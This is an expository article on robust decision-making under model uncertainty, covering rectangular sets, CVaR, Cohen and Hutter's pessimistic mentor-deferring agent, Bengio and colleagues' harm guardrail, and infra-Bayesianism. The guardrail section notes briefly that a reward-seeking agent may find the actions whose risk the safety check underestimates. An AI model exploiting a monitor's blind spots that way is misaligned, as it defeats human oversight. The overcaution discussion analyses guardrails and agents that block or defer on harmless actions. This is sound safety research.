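A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical model of repeated choice. The agent is in a state s, takes an action a, receives a reward and moves to a new state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a). "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A reward received t steps later is multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is at least 0 and less than 1. The aim is to find a policy that maximises the expected sum of discounted rewards.

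A planner can find this policy without comparing all the policies there are. Let v(s) be the highest expected sum the agent can get from state s onwards. These values satisfy the Bellman equation:

v(s) = maxₐ Σ P(s′ | s, a) · [ r(s, a, s′) + γ · v(s′) ], summed over s′.

The planner guesses the values, puts the guesses into the right-hand side, and repeats with the results. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) shows that each repetition shrinks the largest error to at most γ times its previous size.

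In practice the transition probabilities come from limited data, and a policy that is best for the estimated probabilities may do badly under slightly different ones. A robust Markov decision process therefore has a set 𝒫 of plausible probability tables instead of a single table. Each table is a scenario, and the planner looks for the policy with the highest value of

min over P in 𝒫 of R(π, P),

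where R(π, P) is the policy's expected discounted reward if P is the true table. The planner still averages over chance events within each table and applies the worst-case rule only to the choice of table.

Researchers have studied such problems since at least 1973. According to *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (2026), Iyengar (2005) and Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005) were the first to propose efficient ways of solving them. Their Bellman equation has a minimum inside the maximum:

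v(s) = maxₐ min over p in 𝒫(s, a) of Σ p(s′) · [ r(s, a, s′) + γ · v(s′) ].

Here 𝒫(s, a) is the set of plausible probability distributions over what follows action a in state s. The planner finds the least favourable distribution for each action, then picks the action with the best worst-case result.

### A headwind in both directions

This equation gives the true worst case only if the set of tables is rectangular, meaning that any plausible probabilities for one state and action can occur together with any plausible probabilities for another. *Distributionally Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes this condition as a product over all states and actions, 𝒫 = ∏ 𝒫(s, a). The name comes from geometry, where the possible pairs (x, y) fill a rectangle if x can be anything from 0 to 2 and y anything from 0 to 1 regardless of x.

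In many real problems, one unknown fact affects several steps, so the uncertainties at those steps are not independent. Suppose a drone has to deliver a parcel and fly back in a wind of unknown direction. A wind that hinders the drone on the way out helps it on the way back. The outward flight fails with probability θ and the return flight with probability 0.4 − θ, where θ is 0.1 or 0.3 depending on the wind.

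| Scenario | Outward flight succeeds | Return flight succeeds | Both succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| θ = 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.63 |
| θ = 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.63 |
| Rectangular worst case | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.49 |

The planner solves the robust Bellman equation backwards from the last step. The minimum is 0.7 for both flights, but it requires θ = 0.1 for the return flight and θ = 0.3 for the outward flight. Multiplying the two minimums gives 0.49, the chance of success if the wind changes direction when the drone turns back. Both real possibilities give 0.63, so the chance of success was never uncertain.

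If a van would succeed with probability 0.55, the planner sends the van and gives up 8 percentage points whatever the wind direction. The gap also grows with the length of the plan. Over five round trips, the chance that every flight succeeds is about 10 per cent, but the rectangular calculation gives about 3 per cent. In *Lightning Does Not Strike Twice*, Mannor, Mebel and Xu (2012) object to rectangular sets because a planner who uses one assumes that all the uncertain quantities take their worst values at once, which rarely happens.

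The double headwind has zero probability and nobody put it on the drone's list, unlike the freak scenario in the first table of actions A and B, which was merely improbable and which someone had put on the list.

### Why planners accept the coincidence

The main advantage of rectangular sets is that they make the problem solvable. With a rectangular set, the worst case for a fixed policy can be found by solving another Markov decision process, in which an imaginary opponent chooses the transition probabilities state by state. For sets of other shapes, even finding this worst case can be NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large instance in a reasonable time. Grand-Clément proves this using the Hamiltonian cycle problem, which is to decide whether a route through a network can visit every point exactly once and return to its start. The proof restates that problem as a question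 about a policy's worst-case reward.

There is a less demanding kind of rectangularity. In an s-rectangular set, the opponent chooses separately for each state, but the choice covers all the actions in that state together. The kind in the equation above, where each action gets its own worst case, is called (s, a)-rectangular. One of Grand-Clément's examples shows how much the difference can matter. An agent repeatedly chooses between two actions. One leads to a state worth 1 and the other to a state worth nothing, and the agent doesn't know which is which. Each choice takes two steps, after which the agent is back at the start. With a discount factor of 0.9, the guaranteed return depends on the set as follows:

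| What the set allows | Best policy | Guaranteed return |
|---|---|---|
| Each action may fail regardless of the other | Any | 0 |
| The first action works with any probability p, the second with 1 − p | Toss a coin every time | 2.37 |
| One action always works and the other never does | Try one, then keep to whichever works | 4.29 |

An agent that knew the right action from the start would earn 4.74. Experience helps only in the third row. In the first row, the opponent makes both actions fail, so the agent has no reason to prefer any policy. In the second, the opponent can set p to one half, which makes the two actions equally good and leaves the agent nothing to learn.

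The second row is an instance of a general result. Grand-Clément shows that if an s-rectangular set is closed and contains every mixture of its members, some optimal policy depends only on the current state. Such policies are simple to compute and store. But an agent that follows one doesn't benefit from its past observations unless somebody uses them to shrink the set, whereas people usually deal with not knowing how the world works by learning.

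### Limiting how much can go wrong

The most direct remedy is to remove the impossible combinations from the set. For the drone, the planner would keep only the tables that some value of θ produces. This gives the correct answer, 0.63, but it requires knowing how the two steps are related and makes large problems hard to compute again.

Mannor and colleagues offer a compromise for planners who don't know the relation but doubt that everything will go wrong together. Each state has nominal parameters, which are the best estimates, and a set of possible deviations. If U is the full rectangular set, their coupled set is

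U(D) = { members of U in which at most D states deviate from their nominal parameters }.

With D = 0, the planner treats the estimates as exact, and with D equal to the number of states, the set is rectangular again. Suppose each of the drone's flights has a nominal failure probability of 0.2 and a worst-case failure probability of 0.3. With D = 1, the guaranteed chance of success is 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, which is still below the true figure of 0.63 but high enough for the planner to choose the drone over the van.

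The choice of D can rest on probabilities. Mannor and colleagues show that if states deviate independently and the expected number of deviations is m, then with probability at least 1 − δ the actual number is no more than

m + (L/3) · [ 1 + √(1 + 18m/L) ], where L = ln(1/δ).

If each of 100 states has a 5 per cent chance of deviating, the expected number of deviations, m, is 5, and with 99 per cent probability at most 13 states deviate. The plander can then ignore every scenario with 14 or more deviations. This calculation assumes that the states deviate independently. If a storm or a recession can upset all the states at once, 100 deviations may be nearly as likely as one, and a planner with a budget of 13 would leave out the most important scenario.

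Whether the planner can solve the problem depends on when the deviations occur. If the opponent must choose the deviating states in advance, the problem is NP-hard in general. If the opponent can wait to see where the agent goes, and the agent notices each deviation afterwards, the planner can work backwards from the end. It only has to keep track of d, the number of deviations still to come at most:

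v(s, d) = maxₐ min { value of a with nominal parameters and budget d, worst value of a with budget d − 1 }.

Mannor and colleagues tested this on a simulated shop that orders stock for 100 days. About 10 customers come on an ordinary day and 20 on a rush day. With a budget close to the expected number of rush days, the shop earned about as much as one that knew how likely rushes were. It did worse with a budget of zero or 100, where 100 means every day could be a rush.

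### Percentiles and the average of the worst outcomes

A planner who has probabilities for the models can use them to decide how much of the bad end to consider. Under a percentile criterion, the planner chooses a policy π and a figure y so as to

maximise y, subject to Pr[ R(π, P) ≥ y ] ≥ 1 − ε.

With ε = 0.05, the policy earns at least y under models that together have a probability of 95 per cent. Delage and Mannor studied this criterion for Markov decision processes in 2010. Robust planning gives a cautious version of the same guarantee. Grand-Clément points out that if the set contains the true table with probability 95 per cent, the chosen policy earns at least its worst-case score with at least that probability. The guarantee is often looser than necessary, because many tables outside the set would also have given an acceptable return.

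Percentiles are seriously flawed as a safety measure because they ignore how bad the excluded cases are. A policy with a 4 per cent chance of −1,000 and a 96 per cent chance of 10 scores 10 at the 5 per cent level, and would still score 10 if the loss were a million.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) avoids this by averaging over the worst fraction f of outcomes. For an uncertain payoff Z,

CVaR(f) = max over c of { c − (1/f) · E[ max(c − Z, 0) ] }.

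The best c is the payoff at the edge of the worst fraction, and the second term subtracts the average amount by which outcomes in that fraction fall short of it. The policy above has a CVaR of −798 at the 5 per cent level, because four fifths of the outcomes in its worst 5 per cent are disasters. When f is 1, CVaR is the ordinary average, and when f is very small, it is the minimum.

CVaR is also a worst case over distributions, namely the lowest expected payoff under any distribution that gives each scenario at most 1/f times its original probability. The soft minimum penalises distributions for straying from the original, whereas CVaR sets a fixed limit on how far they can stray. For actions A and B in the first table, the worst 1 per cent of outcomes averages 39.1 under A and 29.2 under B. The freak scenario makes B score higher only if f is below about 0.011 per cent.

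CVaR depends on whether the planner averages over outcomes or over models. Counting success as 1 and failure as 0, the drone fails 37 per cent of the time, so its CVaR over outcomes is zero for any f up to 0.37. Its CVaR over models is 0.63 for every f, since both models give that chance of success. CVaR over outcomes reflects dislike of ordinary bad luck, while CVaR over models reflects doubt about which model is true. A designer who is worried about wrong models but uses CVaR over outcomes will get an agent that is cautious about bad luck instead of model error.

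### Less conservative methods since 2025

Much recent work keeps the step-by-step calculation and tries to make the sets less pessimistic. *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* considers sets in which all the actions in a state share one limit on the total deviation from the estimates. It reduces each Bellman update to a few simpler problems that a computer can solve quickly. The drawback is that the best policy may have to be random, as in the coin-tossing row above. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) describes d-rectangular sets, which make very large problems manageable by confining the uncertainty to a few underlying dimensions.

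*Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (2026) starts from a coupled set and encloses it in larger rectangular sets, some tighter than others. Every guarantee for a larger set also holds for the coupled one, and a planner can solve the tighter versions with a linear program for each state and action. But tightening can't help the drone, because any set that is rectangular in states and actions and contains both winds must also contain the double headwind, so no such set can give a score above 0.49.

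The same choice arises in offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns only from a fixed dataset and must estimate each action's value. *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares boxes, convex hulls and ellipsoids as sets of possible estimates. Suppose one estimate values two actions at 10 and 0, and another values them at 0 and 10. With a box, the agent takes the lowest estimate for each action separately, so it values both at 0. A convex hull contains only the two complete estimates and their mixtures, so choosing an action by coin toss has an expected value of 5 under every estimate in the set. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) likewise drops rectangularity for uncertain rewards, and describes rectangular sets as conservative but efficient to compute with.

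Some methods don't specify a set of possible models. In robust adversarial reinforcement learning, which Pinto and colleagues introduced in 2017, a second learner applies forces to disrupt the agent during training. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that simulated walkers trained this way walk with a lower centre of gravity. This is a sensible precaution with little downside, but the method doesn't formally guarantee robustness.

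All these methods start from estimates of what usually happens, which limits what they can protect against. Cohen and Hutter object that robust planning requires knowing the approximate transition probabilities in every state, including those the agent is supposed to avoid, so someone must already have observed every kind of failure. Their own agent is meant to avoid failures that have never happened.

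### Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent

Cohen and Hutter's agent doesn't have a fixed list of states. Each of its world-models is a program that takes the whole history of actions, observations and rewards and gives probabilities for what comes next. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. The agent starts with a prior probability for each model and updates it as observations arrive. At every step it does the following:

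1. It ranks the world-models by posterior probability and keeps them from the top down until their total exceeds a number β, which is between 0 and 1.
2. For each policy, it finds the lowest expected discounted reward under any model it has kept. The highest of these scores is the pessimistic value.
3. It draws one world-model and one model of its mentor at random from its posteriors, and calculates how well the mentor would do in that world.
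4. If this figure exceeds the pessimistic value by more than a random margin, or if the pessimistic value is zero, the agent lets the mentor choose the action. Otherwise it follows the policy with the highest score.

The mentor may be a person or an existing policy that people trust. Without a mentor, a pessimistic agent would have little reason to try anything new, since some model it has kept will often predict a bad result. When the agent defers to the mentor, it sees the results of the mentor's actions.

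The designer sets the degree of pessimism through β. Suppose four models have posterior probabilities of 0.60, 0.30, 0.08 and 0.02. A shortcut earns 0 under the third model and 0.9 under the others, while the usual route always earns 0.5. An agent with β = 0.85 keeps the two most probable models and takes the shortcut. At β = 0.95 it keeps three and takes the usual route. An agent maximising the average would take the shortcut, whose expected payoff is about 0.83. A model's probability affects only whether it enters the set. Within the set, a low payoff under a model with 8 per cent of the posterior rules out a plan as effectively as one under a model with 60 per cent. Infra-Bayesian agents instead take the worst case within each hypothesis and then average across hypotheses.

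### Events without precedent

Cohen and Hutter's main safety theorem concerns any event E that has not yet happened, such as an accident of a kind nobody has thought of. If β is close enough to 1, then with high probability the agent will never be the one to cause E for the first time. The designers don't have to describe E or even know about it. The theorem assumes that:

- The true environment is among the agent's models and has a prior probability above zero.
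- The models include every world that a computer could simulate within certain limits on time and memory.
- A program could tell from the history and the next action whether E is happening, within somewhat tighter limits.

The proof constructs a second model, μ_E, that agrees with the true model μ until E happens and gives zero reward forever after. By the second and third assumptions, μ_E is one of the agent's models. Until E happens, μ and μ_E make identical predictions, so no observation can change the ratio of their probabilities.

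It remains to show that the twin stays in the set. The posterior probability of the true model can fall through bad luck, but it is unlikely to fall far. The chance that it ever drops to a fraction δ of its starting value is at most δ, and since the ratio is constant, the same holds for the twin while E has not happened. If the twin's probability stays above 1 − β, the agent must keep it, because all the other models together don't add up to β. Any policy whose next action causes E then has a pessimistic value of zero. Either some other policy has a positive value and the agent prefers it, or every policy scores zero and the agent defers to its mentor. The probability that the agent never breaks the precedent is therefore at least

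1 − (1 − β) / w(μ_E),

where w(μ_E) is the twin's prior probability.

The twin is as far-fetched as the freak scenario, since nothing in the agent's experience suggests that rewards will stop after E. Here, though, the far-fetched scenario makes the agent avoid E without any evidence against it, as the designers want. But this requires a β very close to 1. If the twin has a prior probability of one in a million and the designers accept a 1 per cent risk, 1 − β can be at most one in a hundred million. Cohen and Hutter suggest starting with a long period in which the mentor chooses every action, so that the true model has a high probability by the time the agent takes over.

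The theorem also applies to good events, since a cure that nobody has tried is as unprecedented as a new poison. Once the mentor has caused E, the event has a precedent, and the theorem no longer rules out the agent causing it too.

The theorem is also limited because it concerns only who takes the last step. Cohen and Hutter describe a mentor who tosses a fair coin to choose between heads, which earns 1, and tails, which earns one half. Whatever β is, the agent eventually picks heads more than half the time. An outside observer who suspects a bias will become 99 per cent certain of it, which would probably never have happened if the mentor had made every choice. The theorem allows this as long as one of the mentor's own tosses brings the observer to 99 per cent certainty. Similarly, an agent could create a dangerous situation in which an otherwise harmless habit of the mentor's triggers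 an accident.

### When the agent keeps asking

Cohen and Hutter prove that the probability of deferring approaches zero over time, and that the agent's expected reward becomes at least as high as the mentor's. This holds for every β below 1, because the models the agent keeps eventually make nearly the same predictions as the true one. The proof assumes that the mentor's actual policy is among the agent's models of the mentor, and that every reward the agent actually receives is above some fixed positive number.

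The second assumption is there because the agent defers whenever its pessimistic value is zero. In a world where every reward is zero, a very pessimistic agent will probably keep the true model, under which every policy has a value of zero, and so defer at every step. Designers can avoid this by adding a small constant to all rewards, so that zero never occurs in practice and still represents disaster in the models.

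The agent would also defer forever if β were exactly 1, which Cohen and Hutter exclude. It would then keep every model that fits the history, including those in which all rewards stop at the next step whatever the agent does. Evidence can never rule out all such models, because there is always a next step. This is paralysis with the mentor's action as the baseline instead of inaction, so the mentor still does the work.

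For β just below 1, the agent eventually stops deferring, but the results give no limit on how many times it defers first. Cohen and Hutter say that the usual guarantees about total losses are impossible in such general environments, because a single mistake may be irreversible. Running the agent as defined would also take far too much computation unless its class of models is very simple. They present the agent as an ideal that practical systems might approximate.

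### Weighing each harmful hypothesis

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, apply the same ideas to a guardrail, a separate check that blocks an agent's proposed action if the probability of harm is above a threshold C. The difficulty is that the true probability of harm depends on which theory of the world is true. One of their proposals is to look for a theory that is both plausible and alarming, by choosing the theory τ that maximises

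P(τ | data) · P(harm | action, τ).

The guardrail then uses that theory's probability of harm. Suppose there are three theories:

| Theory | Posterior | Probability of harm | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.018 |
| Second | 0.09 | 0.50 | 0.045 |
| Third | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.010 |

The second theory has the largest product, so the cautious guardrail estimates the risk at 0.50. The average over all three theories is 0.073, and the plain worst case is 1. With a threshold of 0.1, a guardrail based on the average would allow the action, while the cautious guardrail would block it. If the third theory's posterior were one in a million, the cautious estimate would still be 0.50, so a far-fetched theory can't determine the estimate merely by predicting certain harm.

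The proof that this estimate is eventually safe takes two lines. It assumes independent observations from a fixed source and a countable list of distinct theories that includes the true one. With enough data, the true theory τ* has the highest posterior. If τ is the theory with the largest product, then

P(τ* | data) · P(harm | τ) ≥ P(τ | data) · P(harm | τ) ≥ P(τ* | data) · P(harm | τ*).

Dividing by P(τ* | data) shows that the chosen theory's probability of harm is at least the true probability. The proof doesn't establish how much data is enough, and an agent's observations are usually not independent, because they depend on its earlier actions.

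For that case, Bengio and colleagues again take the highest risk over a set of theories, much as in Cohen and Hutter's agent. They go through the theories from highest to lowest posterior probability and keep each one whose probability is at least α times the combined probability of all theories up to and including it. In the table, α = 0.05 keeps the first two theories and α = 0.005 keeps all three. If α is less than δ times the true theory's prior probability, then with probability at least 1 − δ the highest risk in the set is never below the true risk. This is again because the true theory's posterior probability is unlikely to fall far below its prior.

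Bengio and colleagues tested both guardrails on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. Each arm's average reward depended on a hidden list of ten zeros and ones, and the agent began by giving all 1,024 possible lists equal probability. If a single reward was too high, the machine exploded and the game ended, so the agent's preference for high rewards conflicted with safety. They ran 10,000 games of up to 25 turns for each version. For comparison, they included a guardrail that averaged over the theories and another that knew the true risk.

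With α close to 0, the guardrail blocked almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α close to 1, it blocked very little, and explosions were frequent. In between, its results were closer to those of the average, sometimes better and sometimes worse on both reward and explosions. The guardrail that multiplied posterior by harm was about as conservative as the one with a low α. Even knowing the true risk didn't help at a threshold of 0.1, because a 10 per cent risk on each of 25 turns gives a 93 per cent chance of an explosion.

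So the experiment gives no clear reason to prefer the cautious guardrails to the average, partly because of its design. The experimenters drew the hidden list from the same distribution that the agent started with, so the average used a correct prior, and a worst-case rule is most useful when the prior is wrong. The formal guarantee was also impractical. Each list had a prior probability of 1/1,024, so 95 per cent confidence requires an α below about 0.00005, and the guardrail blocks nearly everything at values that low. At high values of α, the guardrail usually underestimated the risk of actions that had a 50 per cent chance of causing an explosion.

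Bengio and colleagues list overcaution as an open problem, because simple theories that fit any amount of data may still imply that harmless actions are harmful. They suggest that a mentor could help by demonstrating safe behaviour, as in Cohen and Hutter's design. Errors in the risk estimates are harder to deal with, because a real guardrail would use a neural network to approximate the posterior, and an agent seeking high rewards may find the actions whose risk the network underestimates.

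## Infra-Bayesianism: worst case within a hypothesis, average across hypotheses

Cohen and Hutter's safety theorem assumes that one of the agent's models describes the world exactly. Infra-Bayesianism, developed by Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel (who writes online as Diffractor), is a theory of learning and decision for agents that have no such model. Each of the agent's hypotheses describes only part of the world. The agent assumes the worst about whatever a hypothesis leaves open, then averages the results, weighting each hypothesis by its probability.

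### A world too large to model

The usual guarantees for Bayesian agents require the prior to give the true hypothesis a probability above zero, a condition learning theorists call realizability. Diffractor and Vanessa argue in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* that an agent in the real world can't meet this condition. The agent can only use hypotheses it can compute with, but the world includes the agent itself and may include other, more complex agents. A prior over complete descriptions of the world therefore leaves out the true one.

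Other learners cause the same problem even in a small game. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) describes two players who each assume the other's strategy is on a certain list. A strategy that does well against everything on the list may not be on the list itself, so at least one player may face a strategy she has ruled out.

A wrong prior can do little harm on some sequences of data and cause repeated errors on others. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* considers an agent that assumes a coin has a fixed unknown bias, with all biases equally likely. After h heads in n flips, the agent gives the next head a probability of (h + 1)/(n + 2). If heads and tails strictly alternate, this probability approaches one half, which is a tolerable approximation. If the coin instead lands heads once, then tails twice, heads four times, tails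 eight times and so on, the agent does much worse. After 31 flips there have been 21 heads, so it gives heads a probability of 22/33, or two thirds, and the next 32 flips are all tails. It makes the same mistake at the end of every run, and each mistake takes twice as long to correct as the one before.

### From one distribution to a set

The first step towards a remedy is to replace the single probability distribution with a set C of them. Maxmin expected utility is the rule that chooses the policy π with the highest value of

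min over q in C of E_q[u(π)],

where E_q is the expected value under distribution q. C is closed and convex, which means that it includes its boundary and every mixture of its members. Adding the mixtures doesn't change any policy's score. Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler showed in 1989 that the rule follows from a set of axioms about preferences, which Kosoy and Pathak describe as natural. With one distribution in C, the rule is ordinary expected utility, and with every distribution in C, it is the plain worst case.

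*What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* illustrates the rule with a bet. There are two yes–no questions, each with an even chance of "yes". A powerful predictor called Omega chooses which one to ask, and the other player may bet on the answer, winning $1.10 if right and losing $1 if wrong. Bob, a Bayesian, expects to gain 5 cents a round and accepts. But Omega asks a question he will get wrong whenever there is one, and he has only a 1 in 4 chance of being right about both, so he loses 47.5 cents a round on average. Bob would refuse if he thought his answers influenced the facts, but that would be a strange belief. Ingrid, who uses maxmin, considers every way Omega might choose the question. Betting has a negative worst-case value, so she refuses. If Omega actually chose by tossing a coin, refusing would cost her an average of 5 cents a round.

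### Hypotheses that leave things out

An infra-Bayesian hypothesis fixes some properties of the world and contains every probability distribution that has them. Diffractor and Vanessa give the example "every other bit is a 0" for an agent that observes a sequence of bits. This hypothesis contains every distribution in which the even bits are certain to be 0, including those in which the odd bits follow a pattern too complex for the agent to compute. An imagined opponent, whom they call Murphy, chooses the distribution in the set that is worst for the agent.

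The second step is to put a prior over such hypotheses. If hypothesis h has probability p(h) and set Cₕ, a policy's score is

Σₕ p(h) · [ min over q in Cₕ of E_q[u(π)] ].

Suppose an agent sees 100 bits and may bet on each one beforehand, gaining 1 if it is right and losing 1 if it is wrong. It has three hypotheses. With probability 0.5 the even bits are all 0, with probability 0.3 the odd bits are all 0, and with probability 0.2 there is no rule. Each hypothesis leaves all the other bits open. The lowest payoffs are:

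| Policy | Even bits are 0 | Odd bits are 0 | No rule | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never bet | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bet on 0 every time | 0 | 0 | −100 | −20 |
| Bet on 0 for even bits, stopping after a mistake | 50 | −1 | −1 | 24.5 |
| Bet on 0 for even and odd bits, stopping separately for each after a mistake | 49 | 49 | −2 | 38.8 |

The best of these policies risks a small loss to learn which rule holds. A plain worst-case agent with the same three hypotheses would never bet, because every other policy in the table can lose money when there is no rule. The prior prevents this excess caution, since Murphy can rearrange probabilities within a hypothesis but can't shift any from one hypothesis to another.

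A Bayesian can learn the even bits too. Solomonoff induction is an idealised form of Bayesian prediction that considers every computable sequence and favours those that short programs can produce. In 2011 Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane proved that it eventually predicts the even zeros with near certainty, even if the odd bits aren't computable. But the proof is hard, and *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* reports that it is still an open question whether a similar result holds when the even bits are only usually 0. Solomonoff induction is also uncomputable, so no real agent can run it. An infra-Bayesian agent has the rule about even bits as one of its hypotheses.

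### Updating on what the agent sees

A set of distributions isn't enough once the agent makes observations. Diffractor and Vanessa show this with an example in which an agent sees the result of a fair coin flip and then says "heads" or "tails". The agent doesn't know which of two environments it is in. In the first, it earns 1 for naming the side that came up and 0 otherwise. In the second, it earns 0.5 after tails whatever it says, and after heads it earns 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads".

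Before the toss, the best policy that doesn't randomise is always to say "tails", which guarantees an expected reward of 0.5. Naming the side that came up guarantees only 0.25. If the coin lands heads and the agent considers only what can still happen, each answer earns 1 in one environment and 0 in the other, so the agent has no reason to keep to its plan. To choose consistently, it must also count what the plan would have earned if the coin had landed tails, which is 0.5 in the first environment and 0.25 in the second. When these amounts are added to the heads reward, weighted by its probability of one half, saying "heads" scores 1 in the first environment and 0.25 in the second, while saying "tails" scores 0.5 and 0.75. The agent therefore says "tails", as planned, because its worst score is 0.5 rather than 0.25.

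Infra-Bayesian agents therefore store pairs, each consisting of a measure over what may still happen and a constant for expected utility on branches that didn't occur. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) implements planning with such pairs in a finite setting. The comparison in its title is on worst-case robustness, a criterion that favours a worst-case agent, so a win on it doesn't show how much average reward the agent gives up.

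### The stroke objection

A commenter on the infra-Bayesian sequence was suspicious of choosing policies by their worst case. In the worst case you have a stroke in the next few seconds and die, but nobody chooses actions by how well they would turn out in that case. The answer in the comments was that an infra-Bayesian agent doesn't plan for the worst case overall. One of its hypotheses can put an upper limit on the probability of a stroke, and the agent will learn that hypothesis and plan accordingly, assuming the worst only about what it cannot know.

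Whether this answer works depends on what else is in the prior. Suppose a walk is worth 10 and staying at home is worth 0 without a stroke, and either is worth −10,000 with one.

| Hypothesis | Walk | Stay at home |
|---|---|---|
| The risk is at most 1 in 100,000 in both places | 9.9 | −0.1 |
| The risk has no limit in either place | −10,000 | −10,000 |
| The risk is at most 1 in 100,000 at home and has no limit on a walk | −10,000 | −0.1 |

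If the risk has no limit in either place, the two actions tie, so this hypothesis doesn't affect the choice, however probable it is. The original objection therefore fails, because the stroke it describes can happen whichever action the agent takes. The lopsided hypothesis in the last row does affect the choice. The agent goes for a walk only if this hypothesis is less than about a thousandth as probable as the one that limits the risk everywhere. The prior must therefore include a hypothesis that limits the risk and give very little weight to hypotheses that limit the risk of one action but not another.

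Experience can't refute the lopsided hypothesis, since any number of uneventful walks is compatible with it. If the harm were an illness that caused a single loss of 10,000, a long-lived agent could still reasonably walk every day until it fell ill, just as it could bet on even bits until its first mistake. Over 10,000 days the walks would be worth more than 90,000. A fatal stroke also takes away everything the agent would have gained later, so a longer life increases what it stands to lose as well as what it can gain. Learning theorists call an action with irrevocable consequences a trap, and neither classical nor infra-Bayesian theory has a good account of what to do about traps. No theorem therefore supports the claim that the agent "will learn" the right hypothesis in the stroke case.

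The commenter also pointed out that an agent whose hypotheses omit the truth doesn't know the real worst case either. Infra-Bayesianism partly addresses this, because a hypothesis can be true without being complete. The guarantee then holds for whatever the hypothesis specifies, so a hypothesis with no rules is always true but guarantees nothing useful.

### Good luck that no hypothesis explains

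Unexpected good luck can also make an infra-Bayesian agent act badly. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* describes an agent that has learned that a hot stove burns its hand and expects everything else to go as badly as possible. Then the rain stops and it finds a coin. Neither would happen in the worst case, so the agent has no plan for this situation and no reason to avoid touching the stove.

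A worst-case score hardly depends on what a policy does after events that Murphy would avoid. Suppose the agent loses 1 point when it touches the stove, and each turn also brings either a good event, with no loss, or a bad one, with a loss of 3. The agent's only hypothesis allows any sequence of events. Consider a foolish policy that touches the stove as long as good and bad events have strictly alternated. If they keep alternating, the agent loses an average of 2.5 points a turn, 1.5 from the events and 1 from the stove. Murphy can do more damage by making every event bad, but then the agent would lose 3 points a turn under any sensible policy too. The foolish policy therefore has almost no regret under the hypothesis, even though it makes the agent touch the stove every turn in a world where events do alternate.

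A hypothesis that predicts most of the good events is enough to rule out this kind of mistake. Suppose good events occur on exactly those turns whose number is divisible by a square larger than 1, such as 4, 8, 9 and 12, which make up about 39 per cent of turns. The agent lacks this rule but has a hypothesis in which every fourth and every ninth turn is good, which covers a third of all turns. Under that hypothesis, a sensible agent loses at most 2 a turn on average. An agent that touched the stove whenever it saw the full pattern could lose about 2.82, because Murphy would allow a few extra good events to cause the burns. A policy with low regret under this hypothesis therefore can't contain that mistake.

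One could add hypotheses in which unexplained events cause an average loss of at most c, but it is difficult to choose the period to average over. If the hypothesis requires some good events in every 100 turns, an environment with longer and longer runs of good and bad events eventually violates it, and the original problem returns. Averaging over the agent's whole life makes the hypothesis depend on how long the agent lives, which breaks the definition of learning. For example, a stove might burn the agent for the first half of its life and turn things to gold afterwards. However long the agent lived, it could test this only by spending half its life touching the stove.

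### Regret bounds and what they assume

The learning results measure regret against a guarantee. Let V* be the highest expected reward per round that an agent could guarantee if it knew the true hypothesis but not Murphy's choices. After T rounds,

regret = T · V* − expected total reward.

Minimax regret, as used in the earlier sections, compares a policy with the best one available in each scenario. Appel and Kosoy (2025) avoid that comparison in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* because, in some robust Markov decision processes, regret against the best action in hindsight must grow exponentially with episode length.

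The simplest results concern bandits, problems in which an agent repeatedly chooses one of several options, called arms, and observes an outcome. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) gives each arm a fixed but unknown set of distributions, from which an adversary picks one each round. With finitely many arms, the agent can learn by playing the arm with the best average so far and trying the others less and less often. If its current arm does worse than another arm's guaranteed average, it eventually switches, so regret per round falls to zero. The result extends to problems with finitely many states if the agent can always get from any state to any other whatever the adversary does, a condition that excludes traps.

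When a class of hypotheses is countable and the prior gives each one a probability above zero, regret becomes small under every hypothesis if and only if the average regret under the prior becomes small. But the prior still affects how soon regret becomes small under each hypothesis, because a hypothesis with a probability of 1 per cent can have 100 times the average regret.

Appel and Kosoy also show that if several hypotheses are true at once, an agent with low regret on all of them gets at least roughly the best of their guarantees. If the even bits are 0, the hypothesis without rules is also true and guarantees nothing, but the agent still gets roughly what the even-bits hypothesis guarantees, or more. Their method estimates outcomes with a kind of prediction market in which each hypothesis has a bettor who profits when the market's forecasts contradict it. These bettors don't prevent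 overoptimism. If an arm pays 0.8 and the true hypothesis is that it pays at least 0.7, a forecast of 0.9 never contradicts the hypothesis. So the market includes an extra, pessimistic bettor who profits whenever forecasts are too high.

For robust Markov decision processes with S states, A actions and T episodes of H steps each, this gives regret of order H·√(S³AT), ignoring logarithmic factors. The earlier bound grew as T^(2/3), which is 10,000 for a million episodes, compared with 1,000 for √T. The new bound requires that Murphy has a permitted way of acting that always keeps the agent's expected remaining reward at or below 1. It also requires a fixed number of steps and finitely many states and actions. The sets of distributions must be closed and convex but may be unknown, and Murphy may respond to the agent's past behaviour.

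Appel and Kosoy's algorithm takes too long to run on large problems, and nobody knows whether a fast one can achieve the same dependence on T. In October 2026, Kosoy and Pathak found a fast algorithm for a narrow class of bandits. In these bandits, arms are points in one ball and outcomes are points in another, the reward is linear, and each hypothesis is a set of linear equations that the average outcome must satisfy. The solution set of these equations must also not be tangent or nearly tangent to the outcome ball. Under these conditions, regret grows as √T up to logarithmic factors, which no algorithm can improve on.

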